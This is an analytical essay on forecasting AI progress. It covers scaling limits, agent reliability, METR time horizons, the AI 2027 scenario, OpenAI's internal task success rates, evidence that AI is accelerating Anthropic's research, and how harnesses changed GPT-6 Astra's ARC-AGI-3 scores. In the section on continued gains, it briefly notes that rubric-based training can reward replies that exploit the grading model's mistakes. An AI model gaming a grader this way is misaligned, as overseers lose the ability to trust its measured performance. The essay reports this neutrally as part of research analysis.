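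Soon after the interview, Sutskever wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, although people often cite the interview as a forecast of a plateau. He thinks that something important will still be missing, and that finding it will take research instead of larger training runs. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045, a range too wide to test the forecast soon.

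### Unreliability

Marcus still emphasizes reliability, and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He argues that neural networks reproduce statistical patterns in their training data instead of reasoning with stored facts and rules, which makes their mistakes hard to predict. Stanford HAI found that AI agents still failed about one in three attempts on structured tests.

Average accuracy doesn't show how reliable an agent is. An agent that always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks gets the same score as one that succeeds at every task in 80% of attempts. But the first agent's user can learn which tasks to give it, while the second's has to check everything. In early 2026 Stephan Rabanser, working with Kapoor, Narayanan and others, measured the reliability of 14 models, including how consistent they were and how well they handled small changes to a task. Reliability had improved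 only slightly, though accuracy had risen a great deal.

Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argued in 2025 that scaling cannot solve this with an acceptable amount of compute, because making errors ten times rarer could take 10^10 times as much. But other methods can reduce errors without more training compute. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer had come up several more times than any other.

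Suppose a model gets a move right 99.8% of the time, there is only one plausible wrong move, and an answer needs a lead of three votes. The chance of accepting the wrong move is then about

(0.002/0.998)^3 ≈ 8 × 10^−9

or one in 120 million, so the model has about a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Without voting, its chance would be practically zero. The method depends on independent errors and on knowing in advance what the steps are. If a model misunderstands a contract in the same way every time, voting will confirm the mistake.

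More capable models are not always more useful, either. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra, then the newest leading model, more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, but it fits the finding that reliability and ability improve at different rates. The argument from unreliability implies slower adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences, but not that capability will stop rising. Marcus gives no date by which current methods must fail.

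### Hooker on the declining value of size

Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere and later co-founded Adaption Labs, argued in an essay in late 2025 that building ever larger models was becoming a poor way to make progress. Smaller models now often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, did better than Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion. She also notes that developers can often remove a large share of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that much of its size is wasted.

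In a newer example from the Index, Stanford HAI's editors report that OLMo 3.1 Think matched Grok 4 on several tests with only 32 billion parameters, nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4. They credit this to careful selection and cleaning of OLMo's data. The AI100 panel also expects smaller models to matter more, but Hooker was one of its 12 members, so this isn't independent support.

Comparing a new small model with an old large one shows that methods have improved, but not that size has stopped helping, because the developer could apply the same methods to a large model. A fair test of size compares a small and a large model built with the same methods and data, and the larger one usually still performs better. Some improvements even work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented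 numbers for a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. The design might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but 75% in a run of 10^25.

Hooker predicts a change of method and says it has already begun. She is right that data selection, post-training and inference compute matter more now than they did in 2020. But OpenAI's improvement in pretraining in 2026 is some reason to doubt that larger training runs are no longer worthwhile.

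### The case for continued gains

People who expect progress to continue need only show that some source of improvement will grow fast enough to make up for those that slow down, which they can do without refuting every argument for a ceiling.

Better algorithms and data are the most established source. Multiplied together, the two gains that Patel and Han measured mean that developers in 2025 needed about 44 times less compute than in 2019 for the same score, an improvement of almost 1.9 times a year. If training compute also grows 3.3 times a year, the combined rate is about 6.3 times a year. If growth in compute fell to 1.5 times a year, the combined rate would be about 2.8. Since each doubling of compute brings a roughly constant gain, progress would slow to a little over half its former pace.

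That may be too optimistic, because the two sources are not independent. Neil Thompson and other researchers at MIT found in November 2025 that most of the measured progress in algorithms came from changes whose benefits grow with scale, such as the switch to the transformer. For small models, progress had been much slower than previously estimated. A shortage of chips would therefore also reduce the gains from new algorithms.

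New training signals could extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming. One method replaces the single right answer with a rubric. For a medical question, doctors might list a dozen points that a good reply should cover, such as asking about other medicines, and a second model checks the reply against each point. In 2025 experiments, models trained this way gave better medical answers than models trained on a single overall mark. But the second model can make mistakes, and training then rewards replies that exploit those mistakes. This source of progress has no obvious end date, though it probably works less well where experts disagree about what a good answer contains.

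AI systems can also help to improve AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and a computer tests them, had sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. OpenAI credits AI with only part of its recent progress in pretraining.

Some researchers think this help could grow into a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do all the research and progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips. Whether it would depends on a number usually called r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If efficient software lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, each doubling takes

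2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and progress speeds up. With r = 0.8 it takes 19% longer, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the work. A 2025 estimate from Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, put r at about 1.2 but allowed values from 0.4 to 3.6, so it doesn't settle the question.

Estimates of r may also be too high because they come from years in which compute was growing. Some algorithms became valuable only because training runs got larger, so the same research would have achieved less with a fixed number of chips. Davidson accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute hardly changes in that time. He wants them to publish the data that would test his guess.

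## AI 2027, expert surveys and the length of tasks AI can do

In late 2026, forecasts of when AI will match people range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, so much of the debate has shifted to something people can measure now, which is how long a task an AI system can finish on its own. That length has doubled every few months on test tasks. It is far shorter on the tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google give their models, and how fast it is growing there depends on how often the model has to succeed.

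### Dates for human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 forecasts, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' forecasts were similar to other people's, and forecasts that had already failed were similar to those whose dates hadn't yet arrived. If people in every decade say "about 20 years", the answer can't depend much on the state of the technology. Twenty years is soon enough to be exciting, but few people will check a forecast that far ahead. A single expert's date therefore deserves little weight, although one of these forecasts may still come true.

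Surveys of many experts average out individual quirks. The research group AI Impacts asks people who have published at leading machine learning conferences when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It separately asks about full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

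| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and the first date moved 13 years closer.

The last column is a reason not to take any of these dates literally. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, yet respondents in 2023 put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, attributes the later date to the time it takes to deploy AI in the economy, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. More likely, people answer differently when they picture whole occupations instead of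 tasks. Sarma and colleagues also report that the framing of a question can shift the answer by ten to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI, defined as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and their median without that assumption is later. The institute warns that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This suggests that 2050 is too late, but we can't calculate by how much, because professional work includes much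 that benchmarks don't measure.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was about 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026, so the expected wait was still about six years. The wait may be partly because the question requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A median date will never be very informative on its own, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the event happens by that date. Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. That forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01 if 2027 passes without it and 0.81 if it arrives, provided people can agree on whether it has arrived. Smaller milestones are easier to check. Respondents in 2016 expected machines to write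 high school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do this in 2022.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the nonprofit that analyzed OpenAI's pretraining losses, wanted a measure of ability that would saturate more slowly than a benchmark score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete.

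METR first times people with relevant expertise as they do the tasks. The original suite had 170 of them, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and they took people from a few seconds to eight hours or more. Each model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 0.8.

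METR initially estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder pointed out. These values imply that k is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5. The model should succeed about 22% of the time on a task that takes a person 40 hours. If the curve held for very short tasks, the 99% horizon would be around seven seconds.

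The chart, which people often misread, measures tasks by how long they take humans, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish in minutes. Nor can such a model necessarily stand in for an employee for five hours. METR's blog version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that the models of the time could not reliably do even relatively low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

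METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching 59 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It projected that models would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours requires 7.4 doublings, which at seven months each would take until mid-2029.

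Growth has since been faster. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated that the length of tasks AI can do had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. At that rate the 7.4 doublings would be complete in August 2027.

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if its suite includes tasks that are too hard for the model, and by then it was running out of such tasks for the best models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. So for much of 2026, the chart could show that models were improving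 but not how quickly.

### METR's November update and its critics

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version of the measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks should take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach METR's 167-hour month after two more doublings, in the first half of 2027.

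The models did worse on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the reliability of AI agents, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Designing good tests is a normal part of an AI researcher's job, so this weakness matters for how soon AI could do that job alone.

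METR also partly estimates how long the new tasks take people, because timing many people on tasks that last weeks would be very expensive. A task it rates at 80 hours may really take 40, and an error of that size moves a model's horizon by one doubling, or nearly four months of progress.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. He cites limitations of the original tasks that METR itself had listed: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and few punish a mistake severely. He adds that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, many of them from its own network.

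These objections cast more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would halve every model's horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong only if the errors differed between short and long tasks, or if developers had trained their models more and more heavily on tasks like METR's. The second possibility is serious, because the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning are also the easiest for METR to score.

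### AI 2027 and its changing dates

The best-known forecast to rely on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. Each improvement helps to produce the next, and AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

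Kokotajlo had already forecast five years of AI progress in a 2021 blog post, written more than a year before ChatGPT. The post got the general course right but contained errors, such as predicting a wave of AI propaganda that had not materialized by 2025. Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction.

The AI 2027 team compared their forecast for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario put human-level AI roughly 26 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 40 months and arrive in August 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in about March 2028.

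One of AI 2027's missed forecasts was that an agent would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still at 77.2% that autumn. Part of the apparent delay came from faulty problems in the test, which put 85% out of reach even for a perfect programmer.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also overestimated AI progress in 2025. He had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by that summer. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than in earlier years but without a very large jump, and he lowered his probability that AI would soon automate all AI research.

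The AI Futures Project also moved its dates back. Its December 2025 model gave May 2031 as the representative date for an AI that does nearly all programming and July 2034 for superintelligence, partly because it allowed for shortages of electricity, data centers and chips, as 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) explains. Kokotajlo said at the time that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*.

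In November 2026 the group reversed course. All its forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their main reason, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If METR is right about how much of this speed-up is due to AI, it is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had given acceleration of this kind only about a 4% chance. His co-author Eli Lifland moved his median from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

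Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but two shifts of several years within twelve months show how weakly the evidence constrains the date. Much of the instability comes from exponential growth. Ten more doublings take 40 months if each takes four months and 70 months if each takes seven, so a modest disagreement about the present rate changes the forecast by two and a half years.

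### Task success inside OpenAI and Google

Companies now have records of how AI agents perform on researchers' real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses an AI classifier to estimate, from its researchers' sessions, how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

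OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. The share was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. For tasks of two to four hours, the share doubled between March and October, as the first two rows of the table show. The last two rows are rough estimates made by applying METR's formula to each month's two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

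| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who correctly predicted early on that solar power would become cheap, carried out a fuller analysis in November in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. After adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on OpenAI's tasks that take about 16 minutes. For Google, which released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, he gets nine minutes. Extrapolating METR's chart to the latest models gives horizons 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google. The original AI 2027 scenario overshoots by a factor of more than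 100.

Exponential growth would close even that gap fairly soon. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach the scenario's present level on real work in about 27 months, or early 2029. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take about 20 months.

This works only if performance on real tasks improves as fast as on METR's, and Naam argues that it doesn't. He found that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. The rough calculation above also shows slow growth in the 80% horizon, which would take some 19 months to double. At that rate, 6.6 doublings would take more than ten years. But the implied 50% horizon doubled in five months, nearly as fast as METR's, so the same data can support either side, depending on the success rate used. The 80% values are less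 certain, because they extend the curve down to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the table.

One possible explanation is that some failures have nothing to do with a task's length, such as when a request is unclear or a tool breaks. If a tenth of requests fail whatever the model does, it must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. For a model with the success curve of Claude Opus 4.5, that would cut the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to about eight. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how many there were.

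The two kinds of horizon may also be based on the working times of different kinds of people. METR mostly timed skilled people who had never seen the project before. When it compared such people with the maintainers of a software project, the newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced staff, a task it rates at 16 minutes might count as two or three hours on METR's scale. Naam accepts that a tenfold difference was to be expected, and AI 2027 had allowed for one. Dividing his factor of 33 by ten leaves 3.3, which is less than two doublings.

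Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The rates will understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks the agents do well and delegate those. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes might explain part of the improvement.

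An agent that fails half the time can still save work if its mistakes are easy to spot. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey, researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power for three months rather than lose the agents. This is weaker evidence than customers' spending would be, because OpenAI sells the agents and its staff don't pay for them. It is still evidence against the idea that a 16-minute horizon makes agents useless.

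The internal data are strong evidence that a model's benchmark horizon is not the length of a job it can take over. They are much weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because OpenAI has published only a few months of results and Google has published results for only one period.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI 2027 depends on AI agents speeding up the research that produces better agents. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for 11 weeks. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised if the true figure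 were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarizes the argument that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate, AI would have contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without that contribution progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

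Outsiders cannot check that estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the evidence would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment for its reviews, and in May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

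METR also listed reasons why its figure might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI's earlier use of reinforcement learning, as the blogger nostalgebraist suspected.

Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it is consistent with a doubling of research speed for the company as a whole. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of what it was, so research goes only 1.85 times as fast. The unchanged half, which might be choosing ideas and waiting for experiments to finish, then takes up more than 90% of the time.

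Other evidence points to a smaller effect. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since the end of 2024. That is only 17% faster, even though OpenAI's researchers use agents all day, but the two periods overlap, so the comparison may understate any acceleration. OpenAI's staff still credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, although some pretraining researchers had worked out ideas for the successor in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent.

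In July METR had tested research ability more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By METR's uncertain estimate, each 1% improvement takes human contributors about $2,500 worth of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an entry that people had already refined many times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. At budgets above $3,300, people were a cheaper way to improve the entry than any of the six models. The best two models are older than those behind Anthropic's acceleration, so the result may already be out of date.

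Forecasts of AI's effect on the speed of research have also been poor. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt, after overestimating progress in 2025, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better successor. In September, Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it was to sustain itself, but conceded that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

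The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the recent acceleration, according to Naam, and they leave open how much AI contributed. This may still be compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because AI companies also spend heavily on experiments, staff and training data. But METR also considered staff and data and judged them insufficient, and the redactions prevent anyone else from comparing the two analyses in detail.

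The answer affects how long the acceleration can last. Davidson estimates the strength of the loop by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If both rates have doubled, the ratio is unchanged, and progress will slow again when companies can no longer increase their spending as fast. If AI did most of the research while other inputs grew at their old rate, a spending limit would matter less, because each better model would add to the research effort.

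## How much the software around a model changes what it can do

On 3 September 2026 the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same test. A harness is the software that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and determines how much of its earlier work remains available to it. METR's time horizons and the success rates inside OpenAI also come from models working in a harness, so a forecaster needs to know how much of a result depends on it.

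### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, who saw diminishing returns in vision and speech in 2017, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, because a high score on a familiar task may only reflect how much developers prepared the system for it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds.

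In a 2020 contest on the first version of ARC-AGI, which drew 913 teams, the best program solved about 20% of the puzzles, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Larger language models barely improved scores until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, so that version remained difficult for about five years. ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes, came out in March 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both versions, the blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

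Some of that progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colors in its reasoning, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI. The foundation suspects that the training data for developers' models included many such puzzles, whether intentionally or not.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, see what changes and work out how to win a series of levels, each building on the ones before. ARC Prize used a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished all of it the first time they played it.

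The score for each level compares the model with the median person who completed that level:

level score = (person's actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a score near 100% requires a model to finish nearly every level about as efficiently as the people who finished it. Many people didn't finish, and OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records of play that the foundation's average human tester scored 48% on the public games. At launch, no leading model scored above 0.5%.

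### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface. Between moves, the model keeps the notes in its visible replies but loses its private reasoning. If it discovers that touching a gray block restarts the level, it must write this in a visible reply or discover it again later.

The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI offers to all its business customers. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes the conversation when it grows too long for the model's working space, which happens quickly in a game. The harness that ARC Prize used in July kept only the latest 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model had access to only about the last 40 screens, and some games run to hundreds of moves.

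ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The better run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, probably because the model didn't have to work out the game again before every move.

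Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. In its instructions at the March launch, ARC Prize told models that their entire visible reply would carry over to the next turn. A model with private reasoning switched off may reason in that reply instead, and so still have its reasoning on the next turn.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because models from all companies can take the test under the same conditions. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to win the games with only its own notes. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared 7.8% with 99.9% instead.

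The Standard harness is not entirely neutral, though. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. The human testers could also remember their thinking from the previous move. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general settings available to any customer are acceptable if testers report them and their cost, but that software made for the benchmark is not.

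We should therefore use 62.7% to compare Astra with other models and 99.9% to judge how well a customer could get it to play games like these. Neither figure settles whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize does not claim that it is, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

Software made for a benchmark can raise scores simply because it contains its designers' knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game without help and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

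NVIDIA got a better result by running Claude Opus 5 in AVO, a more general agent system that it had first used to write faster programs for graphics processors. AVO saves what the model has learned to storage outside the model's working space, and a supervisor program intervenes when the model keeps repeating itself without making progress. Opus 5 with AVO scored 100% on the 25 public games, while ARC Prize had reported about 30% for Opus 5 on games it keeps off the web. NVIDIA warns that this is not a controlled comparison. The model ran at a different reasoning setting, and a perfect score on public games proves little by itself, since ARC Prize published a program that gets 100% by replaying people's moves.

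### How tools, memory and checkers help

A search tool supplies facts that the model's parameters don't contain. The model writes a query, and the harness runs it and adds the results to the model's input. A model that finished training in March can then answer a question about an election in May. But it has to find the right page and read it correctly, and a false or outdated page can still mislead it.

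A model can calculate exactly by running code. Suppose a model writes out a 40-digit product and gets each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors. The whole number will be right only 0.99^40, or 67%, of the time. If the model writes a one-line program instead, the computer gets every digit right, as long as the model copied the two numbers correctly. In a maze game with guards, Astra used a code tool to write a program that found routes. It then added programs that handled combat, predicted the guards' movements and checked those predictions against the screen.

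Automatic checkers make repeated attempts worthwhile, as in mathematics. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, a perfect checker will find a right answer within ten attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). Without a checker, a user who picks one of the ten answers at random is right only 30% of the time.

The 97% figure is also correct only if the model has the same chance of solving every problem. Suppose instead that it has a 60% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of the set and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 30%, but ten attempts with a perfect checker would solve almost all of the first half and none of the second. That is about 50% of all the problems, and a hundred attempts would solve practically no more.

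### Where more inference compute stops helping

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how far such gains go. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than testers usually allow. When a model's working space filled up, the harness summarized the earlier part. Models could submit any number of answers. In half of the runs, the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it reported only that the answer had been saved.

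The last column of the table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in tokens that produced it.

| Test | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
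| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving when they reached the token limit. The gain in points alone suggests a plateau, but the token budget grew by little more than a third. All ten models tested on a separate set of 71 hacking challenges were also still improving at the limit, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. On HealthBench, every model had leveled off by 16,000 tokens. These figures are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

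McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps when a task gives the model something useful to do with it, such as running a program or testing an idea. They also warn that a flat curve may be specific to their harness, and that another harness might produce further gains.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting models submit again added 25 points when they learned whether they were right and 9 when they didn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates what a user would get, because the study counted a question as solved if any submission was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most tests. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

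The study also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. On HealthBench, the chance of at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%, but a patient with ten different replies usually can't tell which is best. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, because each short attempt had fewer tokens in which to make progress.

### Forecasting the system or the model

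Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that people pay too much attention to models. They defined a compound AI system as one that combines several components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search tool and other programs. They expected such systems to give the best results in future, even though they saw no clear end to the gains from scaling models.

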